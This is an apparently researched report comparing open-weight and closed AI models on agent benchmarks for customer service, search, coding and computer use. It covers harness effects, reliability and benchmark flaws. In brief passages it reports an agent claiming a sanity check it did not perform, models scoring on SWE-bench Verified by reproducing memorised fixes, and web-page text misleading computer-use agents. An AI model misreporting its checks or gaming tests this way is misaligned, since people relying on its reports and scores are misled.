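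But BrowseComp scores depend heavily on how long an agent may search and how its harness handles earlier context. Z.ai found that GLM-4.5's accuracy rose steadily as it took more turns, and Moonshot allowed K2 Thinking up to 300 steps. According to Kimi's notes for K2.5, the successor to K2 Thinking, both K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 discarded their accumulated context on BrowseComp. The notes mention no such help for the closed models. In the other search tests, a model that ran out of context failed the question.

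Scores also depend on the search engine. Chen, Ma and colleagues argue in *BrowseComp-Plus* that agents tested on BrowseComp are hard to compare fairly because they use commercial search services whose workings are hidden and whose results change. The December figures also omit GPT-5.2, so they can't show that open-weight models had overtaken every closed one. Still, K2 Thinking could do long searches that K2 could not, and differences in settings are unlikely to explain a rise from 7.9 to 60.2.

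### Valid calls, finished tasks and repeated success

An agent can make correct tool calls and still fail at the user's task. Z.ai had people work through 52 programming tasks with several models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness. GLM-4.5's tool calls succeeded 90.6% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4's 89.5%, but GLM-4.5 won 21 of their head-to-head comparisons, lost 26 and tied five.

Yao and colleagues found the same kind of problem when they examined GPT-4o's failures on the shop tasks. The model usually chose the right type of tool, but more than half of the failures came from a wrong detail in the call, such as the wrong lamp for an exchange, or from missing or incorrect information in its messages to the customer. A leaderboard that checks calls against a known answer can catch some of these mistakes, but it can't show whether an agent stops after fixing only one of a customer's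 several orders.

A business also needs the agent to succeed every time. To measure this, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent completes the same task in all of $k$ separate attempts. If it attempts a task $n$ times and succeeds $c$ times, the estimate is:

$$\text{pass}^k = \text{the average over tasks of } \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Pass^$k$ is the share of all possible sets of $k$ attempts in which every attempt succeeded. For example, a task that the agent completed in six of eight attempts contributes 15/70, or 21%, to pass^4.

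Moonshot ran each τ²-bench task four times and published the average, which was 66.1% for K2. If all the tasks were equally hard for K2, its chance of completing one four times in a row (pass^4) would be $0.661^4$, or about 19%. If the tasks differ in difficulty, pass^4 is higher. For example, if K2 succeeded 95% of the time on half of the tasks and 37% of the time on the other half, its average would still be 66%, but its pass^4 would be about 42%. At the extreme, if it always completed two-thirds of the tasks and never completed the rest, pass^4 would equal the average, at about 66%.

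The shop tasks varied in difficulty. GPT-4o completed 61% of them on a single attempt. If they had all been equally hard, it would have succeeded eight times in a row on about 2% of them, but the measured figure was just under 25%. So the model was dependable on some tasks and almost always failed others. A business can plan around that more easily than around random failures, but a shop still could not have relied on the model.

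Two agents with the same average can therefore differ greatly in reliability. Barres and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had about the same single-attempt score on the airline and phone tasks, but its chance of repeated success fell faster on the phone tasks. K2 nearly ties Opus 4 on single attempts, but the two could be far apart on pass^4.

Kimi claims that K2 Thinking can make 200 to 300 successive tool calls, but that figure doesn't show how often it finishes a task correctly. If every call had a 99% chance of being right and no mistake could be repaired, a run of 300 calls would succeed only 5% of the time. An agent that works for that long therefore has to notice and correct its own errors. The customer-service tests hardly measure this ability because their tasks are short. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) puts the average number of tool calls needed at 3.0 for τ-bench and 3.2 for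 τ²-bench.

### Why these scores came close first

Developers can easily train models to call tools by using invented tools and customers. Moonshot based its method of inventing them partly on the one used to generate ACEBench's data, so K2 was trained on material built much like the test. This makes a high ACEBench score weaker evidence of skill with unfamiliar kinds of work, although training on similar material isn't the same as training on the test questions.

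Very small models can gain from this kind of practice too. *ToolLoop* (2026) reports that training on synthetic data raised the score of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters from 64.9% to 72.1% across several ACEBench categories. Training on another synthetic dataset, APIGen, raised the model's score for choosing between similar tools from 68% to 76%, but lowered its score on requests that depended on a user's profile from 64% to 54%. All the retrained models in the comparison did worse than the original on those requests, so it seems easier to teach a model the form of a correct call than how to take account of a particular person.

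The results of these tasks are also easy to check, which makes the tasks convenient to train on as well as to grade. A BrowseComp answer is a short fact, and a customer-service task ends in a database that a program can inspect. Z.ai concentrated its agent training on search and programming because software can verify the actions and answers automatically, which gives plentiful and reliable rewards.

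Moonshot's table offers some support for this explanation. DeepSeek-V3-0324, an open-weight model of broadly similar size without K2's extensive agent training, averaged 48.8 on τ²-bench, more than 17 points below K2. On ACEBench, the two models were only four points apart and all seven models in the comparison scored between 70 and 81, so parity was easier to reach on that test.

### What simulated customers leave out

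Barres and colleagues had two people review each conversation in a sample, and the reviewers found that the simulated customer made errors in 47% of airline conversations, 40% of shop conversations and 16% of phone conversations. Most errors were harmless, but some made the task impossible, for example when the customer asked for something that contradicted the script. This happened in 13% of airline, 12% of shop and 6% of phone conversations. If the same held in Moonshot's tests, a perfect agent would have scored about 88% on the shop tasks, where Opus 4 scored 81.8%, so the leading models would have had little room to pull ahead.

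Simulated customers can also be too easy to please. Yao and colleagues describe one that approved the lamp the agent recommended without checking whether it had the right features. Z.ai rewrote the instructions for its simulated customer to forbid it from ending the conversation while the result is wrong or incomplete. That reduces failures caused by a customer leaving too early, but it also gives the agent extra chances to repair its mistakes, which it would lose when a real customer hangs up.

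Some of the simulated phone customers have a personality. Agents tended to do better with a calm office administrator who is used to smartphones than with a 64-year-old retired librarian who gets flustered by technical terms. But Barres and colleagues concede that their test doesn't explicitly model the gap in understanding between an expert and a beginner, which is a large part of technical support. According to *τ-Emotion-Bench*, neither τ-bench nor τ²-bench tests how agents cope with customers' emotional behaviour.

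### The tests in 2026

By 2026, ordinary customer-service tasks no longer challenged the best models much. In *τ^τ-Bench*, a successor also from Sierra, Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) write that giving a frontier model the policy and tools now makes "a perfectly good agent" if cost is no concern. They therefore ask an AI system to build the agent. The system receives the handbooks, emails and spreadsheets a business might have, and in some tasks a simulated client to interview, and must work out the policy itself. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, produced agents that passed 23.9% of the test conversations, compared with 82.2% for agents built by experts.

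Shi and colleagues also replaced every policy value in the airline and shop tasks, because those tasks had been public since 2024 and a model might remember the answers. They saw far less memorisation of the newer phone tasks. Recent scores on the original airline and shop tasks are therefore doubtful evidence of ability. Memorisation probably matters less for K2's lead on the phone tasks, which were only about a month old when Moonshot released the model.

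Z.ai reported a BrowseComp score of 62.0 for GLM-5 in February 2026, barely above K2 Thinking's score from the previous November. Steel.dev's *BrowseComp* leaderboard, updated in May, carried a warning that it combined results for models alone and models with browsing tools.

Shi and colleagues treat open-weight and closed models as alternatives for the work that the original tests measured. Their system can choose from about twenty models to run the finished agent. A large budget is enough to use either Claude Opus 5 or the open-weight Kimi K3 for every conversation, while a small one limits the system to models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-30B-A3B.

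## Coding agents: what developers reported on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks from real Python projects, came out in August 2024, and its scores soon became standard in announcements of new models. Terminal-Bench followed in May 2025 and covers a wider range of command-line tasks. Between December 2024 and December 2025, the best open-weight score on SWE-bench Verified rose from about 42% to about 73%, and the best closed score rose by almost as much.

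### A bug in SymPy

The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from a larger set that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues presented in *SWE-bench* (2023). They started from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python projects and kept 2,294 that fixed a reported problem and came with tests.

1. *Repository.* The agent receives a copy of SymPy's code from before the fix. Codebases in SWE-bench average about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines.
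2. *Issue.* It also receives a user's bug report. The function `kernS` should turn the text "(2*x)/(x-1)" into a formula, but it crashes because it uses a variable, `kern`, that has no value yet.
3. *Edits.* The agent has to find the function and change it so that this case no longer fails. It can run the user's example to see the crash and run it again after the change.
4. *Hidden tests.* A program then runs tests that the agent has never seen. One checks that `kernS` now returns the right formula. Others passed before the change and must still pass, which catches fixes that break something else. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

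Many of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair. In one, the bug report described a setting in the scikit-learn library that had no effect, but the hidden test required a warning with exact wording that wasn't in the report. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three reviewers for each. OpenAI discarded a task if any reviewer found a serious fault, which removed 68% of the tasks, and chose the final 500 from the rest.

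Most of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified are short. Reviewers estimated that an experienced developer would need less than 15 minutes for 196 of them and more than an hour for 45. A high score is therefore good evidence that an agent can make small repairs in a large codebase, but weak evidence that it can complete work that would take a developer a day.

### A graphene measurement

A Terminal-Bench task consists of an instruction, an isolated computer, a reference solution and a set of tests. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page quotes an example in which the agent receives a file containing the Raman spectrum of graphene, which is the spectrum of the laser light that the sample scatters. The agent has to fit two known peaks in the spectrum.

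The file lists wavelengths in nanometres, but physicists usually give the positions of these peaks in wavenumbers. Terminal-Bench's launch post describes an agent that looked for the peaks at the usual wavenumber values without converting units. The fitting software still produced an answer, with negative peak heights and enormous widths. The agent announced a sanity check but accepted the result anyway.

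Other Terminal-Bench tasks involve configuring networks, analysing data or compiling the Linux kernel. Terminal-Bench (2025) released the first version, with 80 tasks, on 19 May. Its standard harness, Terminus, gives every model a single tool, a terminal window to type into.

Merrill and Shaw (2025) released Terminal-Bench 2.0 in November, with harder tasks and more checking. They had found, for example, that a task that required downloading from YouTube could be solvable one day and not the next, because YouTube kept changing its defences against bots. Scores on the two versions are not comparable, although developers announced scores on both within a few weeks of each other.

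### Fixed procedure or free agent

Neither test dictates how the model should work. In 2024, researchers often got better results by setting the steps in advance than by letting the model choose them. *Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) divided the job into three stages. For the SymPy bug, the procedure shows the model a list of the project's files and asks which ones look suspicious, then shows it outlines of those files, and finally the relevant code. The model then writes several candidate fixes, along with tests meant to reproduce the crash. Ordinary software runs the tests and picks a fix.

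This procedure solved 32% of SWE-bench Lite, an easier set of 300 tasks, for about 70 cents per task. No open-source agent did better at the time. Xia and colleagues argued that an agent that chooses its own steps may take 30 or 40 turns on a bug, and that an early mistake can mislead it for the rest of the run.

By July 2025 that had changed for models trained as agents. *Kimi K2* gives SWE-bench Verified scores for both methods:

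| Model | Agentless, one patch, no tests | Free agent, one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 51.8 | 65.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025 update) | 36.6 | 38.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 39.4 | 34.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.8 | 54.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.2 | 72.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 53.0 | 72.5 |

Under the fixed procedure, K2 was slightly ahead of Sonnet 4 and about a point behind Opus 4. Working freely as an agent, it was about seven points behind both. K2 could apparently write a fix about as well as Claude when the procedure guided it to the right place, but gained less from exploring the code and testing its own changes. The two older open-weight models gained almost nothing from working as agents, and Qwen3-235B did worse that way.

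Part of Claude's advantage may come from the harness, because Moonshot ran K2 itself but took the agentic scores for both Claude models from Anthropic's publications.

### Several attempts at the same bug

A developer can also run the agent several times and submit the most promising patch. Moonshot did this with K2, using its own software to choose among the patches, and the score rose from 65.8% to 71.6%. Sonnet 4 scored 72.7% with a single attempt and 80.2% with several, so it led K2 by 6.9 points on single attempts and 8.6 points on several. Comparing K2's higher score with Sonnet 4's single-attempt score makes the gap look like only 1.1 points.

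In *Kozuchi Agent*, Bahrami, Kimura and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, eight times on all 500 tasks. Each run solved between 334 and 343 tasks, or about 68%. The model solved 408 tasks at least once, but only 234 in all eight runs.

The system must then pick the right patch without seeing the hidden tests. Each run writes its own tests as well as a patch, and the software applies every run's tests to all the patches. The selected patches solved 374 tasks, or 74.8%, about seven points more than the same model solved in a single run. The method is legitimate, but it takes eight runs per bug, so someone who runs the agent once should expect the lower score.

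### How much the harness can move a score

Harnesses have affected scores on these tests from the start. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite ranged from 2.7% with an early search-based harness to 28.3% with the best one.

Even with better models, scores still depended on the harness. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran three models in seven general-purpose harnesses on 350 repair tasks, three times each. Qwen 3.6-flash solved 38.5% of the tasks in the worst harness and 62.8% in the best. GLM 5.1 had a narrower range, from 62.9% to 73.1%.

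Some of the failures had little to do with programming. When GLM 5.1 had to write its changes as a patch file, 69% of the patches had formatting errors that stopped them from applying, and the model scored 19.3%. It scored 71.2% when the test software collected the changes directly from the edited files.

On Terminal-Bench, the ranking of K2 and GPT-4.1 depended on the harness. K2 led by 30.0% to 8.3% in Moonshot's own harness but trailed by 25.0% to 30.3% in Terminus. Moonshot reported both pairs of figures, and either pair alone would be misleading.

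A company that tunes its harness to its own model tends to get a higher score than customers who run the model in their own harnesses. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (Pi, Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 52.4% on SWE-bench Verified tasks in Terminus 2, about 20 points below the usual figure for that model. Some harnesses, including Terminus, can make V3.2 drop its reasoning between tool calls, which may explain part of the difference.

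### A year of published scores

The scores below are percentages on SWE-bench Verified. An asterisk marks launch figures and settings that are commonly quoted but were not checked against the developer's own document, so they are somewhat less reliable than the others.

| Open-weight model | Score | Harness and attempts | Best closed model at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 42.0* | Agentless* | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 50.8* |
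| Kimi K2, July 2025 | 65.8 | Moonshot's command-line and editing tools, one attempt | Claude Sonnet 4: 72.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, July 2025 | 67 | OpenHands, one attempt* | Claude Sonnet 4: 72.7 |
| GLM-4.5, July 2025 | 64.2* | OpenHands, one attempt* | Claude Sonnet 4: 72.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, August 2025 | 66.0* | DeepSeek's own, one attempt* | GPT-5: 74.9* |
| GLM-4.6, September 2025 | 68.0* | unclear | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 77.2* |
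| MiniMax-M2, October 2025 | 69.4 | OpenHands, one attempt* | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 77.2* |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | 71.3* | Moonshot's own, one attempt* | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 77.2* |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | 73.1* | DeepSeek's own, one attempt* | Claude Opus 4.5: 80.9* |

(OpenHands is a free coding harness that anyone can download.)

Open-weight models made most of their progress in the first half of 2025. Some of the rise from 42.0% to 65.8% came from switching from Agentless, which follows a fixed procedure, to agents that choose their own steps, since K2's scores under the two methods differ by 14 points. But the older DeepSeek and Qwen models gained little or nothing from the switch, so the rise cannot be due to the change of harness alone and also reflects the new models having learned to work as agents.

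The gap to the best closed model changed much less. It was about nine points in December 2024, between six and nine in July 2025, and about eight in December 2025. In November 2025, K2 Thinking came within six points of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and within four of GPT-5, but Claude Opus 4.5 was released later that month. By then, open-weight models had passed the scores of closed models from the previous spring but had not caught up with the current ones.

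Developers could make the gap look smaller by choosing which rival to compare against and which settings to use. Alibaba reported a one-point gap between Qwen3-Coder and Claude Sonnet 4, based on its own test of Sonnet 4, which produced a score almost five points lower than the one Anthropic reported.

A one-point gap is also too small to mean much on 500 tasks. Bahrami and colleagues calculated a 95% confidence interval of 70.8% to 78.4% for their score of 74.8%. Two models that attempt the same tasks can be compared more precisely, but only if both run under the same conditions.

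### Terminals, other languages and longer jobs

K2 was further behind on several tests that developers highlighted less often. In Moonshot's own harness, Claude Opus 4 scored 43.2% on Terminal-Bench, 13 points more than K2.

The later Terminal-Bench 2.0 was hard for all but the strongest models. According to Pi and colleagues, Qwen3-Coder-480B scored 23.9% and gpt-oss-120b scored 18.7%. Qwen3-Coder was about level with GPT-5-mini, a smaller closed model, at 24.0% and Grok 4, a former leader, at 23.1%. Alibaba had reported that the same Qwen model performed comparably to Claude Sonnet 4 on SWE-bench Verified.

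K2's results for languages other than Python were mixed. On Multi-SWE-bench, K2 solved 18.3% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 29.2%, a much wider gap than on Python. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which also consists of real bug reports, K2 solved 47.3% and Sonnet 4 solved 51.0%. Moonshot did not run Opus 4 on that test because of the cost.

SWE-bench Multilingual also leaked answers. Zheng and colleagues found that its test computers still held each project's later history, including the official fix, so an agent could look it up. When they removed that history and reran eight models, none improved. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8 points and Kimi 2.6 lost 5. Those are 2026 models, and nobody has shown how much the leak helped 2025 models, but the leak makes a four-point difference hard to interpret.

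Open-weight models can score low in another language without being behind closed models in it. Bahrami and colleagues' system solved 74.8% of the Python tasks but only 32% of the Java tasks in Multi-SWE-bench. It still ranked fourth of 42 systems on the Java test, so those tasks must have been difficult for closed models too.

There is less evidence on longer tasks, and it is mixed. In PaperBench Code-Dev, a model must write the code for a published machine-learning paper. K2 scored 27.8% and Sonnet 4 scored 43.3%, one of the widest gaps in Moonshot's coding results. But on SWE-Lancer, which uses paid freelance jobs, K2 scored 39.1% and Sonnet 4 scored 40.8%. K2 may have struggled with particular kinds of long task rather than with long tasks in general.

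### Coding models for a single machine

Several developers also released coding models small enough for one well-equipped computer. Mistral's Devstral 2 Small has 24 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B has 30 billion, of which about 3 billion are active.

In *Dialogue-SWEBench*, King and Flanigan (2026) tested both on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified but withheld the full bug report. The agent starts with a vague request and has to ask a simulated user for the details. The simulated user is a language model that has the full report but can't run code. They tried three harnesses and limited every agent to 100 steps.

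With the best harness for each model, Devstral solved 42.2% of the tasks and Qwen3-Coder-30B solved 32.3%, compared with 58.0% for GPT-5 and 58.8% for GPT-5-mini. In standard OpenHands, which rarely prompted models to ask questions, Devstral solved 26.8% and GPT-5 solved 47.5%. Using a harness that encouraged questions raised Devstral's score by about 15 points.

Small models without specific training for terminal tasks did far worse on them. Pi and colleagues report that Qwen3-32B scored 3.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and gpt-oss-20b scored 3.1%. After they trained Qwen3-32B on synthetic terminal tasks, it scored 27.4%, slightly more than the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder. Training a model for one kind of task can evidently make up for a large difference in size when it is tested on that kind of task.

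*Beyond Benchmarks* (Jain, 2026) describes four months of trying to use small open-weight models for everyday programming. In the most systematic trials, Claude Opus 5.5 supervised a compressed version of Qwen3-Coder-30B. Claude read the project, gave Qwen a limited piece of work, and inspected the result before using it. Hidden tests then checked the code.

On five kinds of small TypeScript task, Claude passed all 15 trials by itself. When the coding was delegated to Qwen3-Coder, 12 of 15 trials passed with one delegation method and 14 of 15 with another. On a second set of 15 tasks with stricter submission rules, Qwen3-Coder passed none of 45 trials.

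Most of the 45 failures came before anyone had tested the code. Software rejected 26 submissions because the model had changed a function's list of inputs, and 13 because the output was not valid JSON, the required data format. In 23 of the 26, the model had only removed an underscore from the start of a name. Jain later ran those 23 without the rule against changing inputs, and 12 passed the hidden tests. The rule was stricter than the code needed, but even without it, at most 12 of the 45 submissions could have succeeded.

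Delegating to Qwen3-Coder did not reduce spending on Claude either. In the first set of trials, Claude usage cost about 14 cents per success when Claude worked alone and 20 to 21 cents when it supervised Qwen3-Coder, because writing instructions and reviewing the results also uses tokens.

These are one programmer's results on small tasks that an AI assistant helped to write. The two sets also used different compressed versions of Qwen3-Coder and different serving software, so the drop from 12 or 14 successes to none can't be attributed to task difficulty alone. Unlike a SWE-bench score, however, the study covers whether correct code arrives in a form that the rest of the system can use.

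### SWE-bench Verified in 2026

By February 2026, OpenAI no longer considered SWE-bench Verified a useful measure of the best models. The top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's engineers examined 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one, the hidden tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the bug report, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails.

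That makes about 82 faulty tasks out of 500. An agent that failed all of them and solved everything else would score about 84%, so the leading agents had little room left to improve legitimately.

Models could still score higher by remembering the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the official fix for at least one task, in some cases almost word for word. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that the engineers had judged almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it mentioned a setting that the hidden tests required and that the project had added in a later version.

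OpenAI did not check any open-weight models for memorised answers. The developers of those models also trained on GitHub code, often including the pull requests, so their models may have benefited just as much as closed ones. The scores of both open and closed models are therefore in doubt, and it is unclear whether memorisation makes the gap between them look larger or smaller.

The test can still distinguish between weaker systems. Bahrami and colleagues compared theirs with 17 other open-weight systems task by task and found a statistically significant advantage over 16 of them. But their system scored 74.8% with a 27-billion-parameter model and eight attempts, almost the same as the top score in August 2025. Near the top, a difference of a few points can come from extra attempts, a better harness or a memorized fix.

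The models' scores spread out again on harder tests. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, a 2026 version with 74 tasks, Terminal-Bench lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 34.4%, Claude Fable 5 at 33.8% and the open-weight GLM 5.2 at 5.1%. GLM ran in Claude Code, a harness Anthropic built for its own models, which may have lowered its score. But Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller closed model running in the same harness, scored 14.6%, nearly three times GLM's score.

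## Computer use: operating a screen with mouse and keyboard

A coding agent works through text, but most software is made for people who look at a screen and click. At each step, a computer-use agent receives a screenshot and replies with a click or some text to type. The usual test is *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). In October 2025 the best open-weight model scored 18 points below the best Claude model on it, but three months later the gap was three points.

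### Zooming out of a spreadsheet

OSWorld gives the agent a virtual machine, a simulated computer that testers can reset after every task. In a review of the test, Epoch AI describes a task in which a spreadsheet is open at 260% zoom. The user complains that the cells are so big that it's hard to click the right one, and asks the agent to zoom out a little.

1. *Screenshot.* The model receives the request and an image of the whole screen, 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high.
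2. *Action.* It has to find the zoom control and write a line of code that clicks on it. For example, `click(300, 540)` clicks 300 pixels from the left edge and 540 from the top.
3. *New screenshot.* If the click missed, the model has to notice that nothing changed and try again.
4. *Finish.* The model outputs DONE, or FAIL if it judges the task impossible. Thirty of the 369 tasks really are impossible, and FAIL is the right answer to those.
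5. *Check.* A program reads the zoom level and gives credit if it is lower than before.

The check covers only the final state. Epoch AI found that clicking one spot on the zoom bar could shrink the sheet to an unreadable 10% and still pass. Other checks are stricter, such as one that reads the browser's stored cookies to confirm that Amazon's are gone.

Finding a control on the screen can be harder for a model than deciding to use it. *UI-TARS* (Qin, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a report on ByteDance's computer-use model, notes that an icon may be only 10 pixels square, or about one part in 20,000 of the screen. It also gives results for ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests only whether a model clicks the right element in professional software. GPT-4o hit 0.8% of the targets, Anthropic's Claude 17.1%, and the largest UI-TARS model 38.1%. That model hit 50.9% of the text targets but only 17.5% of the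 icons.

Agents also have trouble with planning. Xie and colleagues found that they tended to repeat the same action and could not cope with unexpected windows. Text on a web page can also mislead an agent into abandoning its task.

A model without vision can complete some tasks by reading the accessibility tree, a text description of on-screen elements that operating systems provide for tools such as screen readers. In 2024 GPT-4 completed 12.2% of OSWorld tasks this way, the best result of any model, while GPT-4V completed 5.3% from screenshots alone. But the tree can run to tens of thousands of tokens, and some software doesn't support it well.

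### Step limits and OSWorld-Verified

Xie and colleagues stopped each agent after 15 steps. That is enough for most tasks, since the median task needs about six clicks, keyboard commands or text entries, according to Epoch AI. About 12% need more than 20. Later tests allowed 50 or 100 steps, which also gave agents more chances to recover from mistakes. OpenAI's o3 scored 9% with 15 steps and 23% with 100, so a score is hard to interpret without its step limit.

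The tasks also needed repair. In July 2025 XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group that maintains the test, released a revised version after working through about 300 reported problems. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) lists many of them. Some websites had begun to block bots, and one had removed the export function that a task depended on. An instruction to make a background purple didn't specify the shade. The original test also marked a VS Code task as impossible, although an agent could do it by installing an extension.

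XLANG Lab now runs most agents itself for the official results, though trusted institutions can submit their records instead. This makes computer-use scores easier to compare than the coding scores developers publish about their own models. But the lab has a conflict of interest, because it and Moonshot built OpenCUA, one of the leading open models.

The revised test still measures more than the ability to operate a screen. Epoch AI judged that an agent could complete about 15% of the tasks with a terminal alone, and could replace much of the clicking with scripts in another 30%. About 10% of the tasks had serious errors. Many instructions were so ambiguous that the hardest part of the task was guessing what the user meant.

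### How the open models learned to use a screen

The best-known open-weight agents of 2025, DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 and Qwen3-Coder, took only text as input, so operating a screen required a different model. The main options were Alibaba's general vision models, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, and two specialised families, UI-TARS and OpenCUA.

UI-TARS began as Qwen2-VL, an earlier Alibaba model that could already interpret images. Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University trained it on about 50 billion more tokens. They collected screenshots along with the position, type and text of each element, which software can extract automatically. They used this data to create exercises such as describing a tiny button, explaining what had changed between two screenshots, or giving the coordinates of a red Submit button in the top-right corner.

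Examples of whole tasks were much scarcer than labelled screen elements. The public datasets that Qin and colleagues gathered contained 18.4 million such elements but no recordings of multi-step tasks on desktop computers, so the researchers had people record their own work on PCs.

Such recordings contain actions but not the reasons for them, so the researchers had a model write a thought for each step. Because a model that is shown the right action can make up a plausible reason for it, they also had an early version of UI-TARS propose several thoughts and actions without being shown the recorded action, and kept the thoughts that led to it.

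UI-TARS then practised on hundreds of virtual PCs. Fixed rules, a scoring model and human reviewers removed the bad runs, and the rest became training data for the next round. Reviewers also corrected individual mistakes and wrote the next step needed to recover from each one. If the agent had meant to bookmark a page but closed it, for example, the next step was to reopen it. A model trained only on recordings of people working carefully gets little practice in recovering, because those recordings contain few such mistakes.

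The last stage trained the model on pairs of actions, a mistake $a$ and its correction $a'$, by minimising

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p(a')}{q(a')}-\beta\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}\right)$$

Here $p$ is the model's current probability of taking an action, $q$ is that probability before this stage, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The quantity falls as probability moves from the mistake to the correction. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the model can drift from its starting point.

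OpenCUA relied more heavily on recordings of people using computers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) present it in *OpenCUA* as an open foundation for others to build on. The team reportedly recorded people using more than 200 applications and websites on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu, turned the recordings into pairs of screenshots and actions, and had a model write the reasoning for each step. XLANG Lab attributes the success of both UI-TARS and OpenCUA mainly to large amounts of human computer-use data.

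### Scores at the same dates

In January 2025 Qin and colleagues reported that the largest UI-TARS model, then the best open-weight model, completed 24.6% of OSWorld tasks within 50 steps, against 22.0% for Claude. Within 15 steps it completed 22.7%, against Claude's 14.9%. The same month OpenAI launched its Computer-Using Agent, the model behind its Operator product. According to Steel.dev, it scored 32.6% at 50 steps, eight points higher than UI-TARS.

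The results below are percentages on the revised test. They come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of XLANG Lab's official results. An asterisk marks a release status that is widely reported but not checked against the developer's own page.

| Model | Tested | Weights downloadable | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | July 2025 | yes* | 4.4 | – | 5.0 |
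| UI-TARS-72B | July 2025 | yes | 24.0 | 25.8 | 27.1 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | July 2025 | yes* | 24.5 | 27.3 | 27.4 |
| OpenCUA-32B | July 2025 | yes* | 29.7 | 34.1 | 34.8 |
| OpenAI Computer-Using Agent | July 2025 | no | 26.0 | 31.3 | 30.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | July 2025 | no | 31.2 | 43.9 | 41.4 |
| OpenCUA-72B | October 2025 | yes* | 39.0 | 44.9 | 45.0 |
| UI-TARS-2 | October 2025 | no* | – | – | 53.1 |
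| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | October 2025 | no | 42.9 | 58.1 | 62.9 |

Specialised training made a large difference in early 2025. UI-TARS-72B is the same size as Qwen2.5-VL-72B and started from an older Qwen model, but it completed more than five times as many tasks. Alibaba's general models improved later, and Qwen3-VL-235B scored 38.1%, according to Kimi's technical report on K2.5.

By July 2025, OpenCUA-32B had passed OpenAI's agent at all three step limits, but it was nine points behind Claude Sonnet 4 when each model was scored at its best step limit. The gap was similar on SWE-bench Verified that month, where the best open-weight model was about seven points behind.

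In October 2025, open-weight models trailed closed ones by more in computer use than in coding. OpenCUA-72B had passed Claude Sonnet 4, but at 100 steps it was 18 points behind the new Sonnet 4.5. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, MiniMax-M2 was eight points behind Sonnet 4.5. Points on the two tests are not equivalent, but the gap in computer use was also wider in relative terms. OpenCUA-72B completed 72% as many computer tasks as Sonnet 4.5, while MiniMax-M2 fixed 90% as many bugs.

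The October gap also grew with the step limit, from four points at 15 steps to 13 at 50 and 18 at 100. Raising the limit from 50 to 100 steps improved OpenCUA-72B's score by almost nothing and Claude's by almost five points. The open model was probably not far behind at reading the screen and clicking, but made worse use of extra steps to check its work and try again. Kimi K2 had shown a similar weakness in coding, where it nearly matched Claude under a fixed procedure but fell behind when both worked freely.

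Open-weight models had another disadvantage that the scores don't capture, which is that none available in 2025 was close to the best at both writing software and operating a screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do both in the same task. OpenCUA and UI-TARS are what XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* page calls specialised models, trained for computer use without emphasis on other abilities.

### Kimi K2.5 and its successors

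Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. Its developers took a nearly finished version of the text-only K2, added a component that processes images, and trained the whole model on another 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images, including screenshots of operating systems.

The fine-tuning that followed used only text. The examples taught the model to handle images by writing code, and this skill carried over to visual tasks. In preliminary experiments, adding visual examples made the results much worse, possibly because good ones were scarce. This finding is hard to reconcile with XLANG Lab's emphasis on human recordings, though K2.5's pre-training had already included many images. Reinforcement learning then covered tasks that required visual input. In pointing tasks, for instance, the model earned more reward the closer its point was to the target.

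K2.5's score on MMLU-Pro, a text test of general knowledge and reasoning, rose from 84.7% to 86.4% after visual reinforcement learning, so the visual training did not make the model worse with text.

K2.5 scored 63.3% on OSWorld-Verified using only mouse and keyboard actions, compared with 66.3% for Claude Opus 4.5. On SWE-bench Verified, K2.5 scored 76.8% and Opus 4.5 scored 80.9%. The gap in computer use was now about as small as the gap in coding, and a single downloadable model could do both. K2.5 also matched Sonnet 4.5's computer-use score four months after Anthropic released it.

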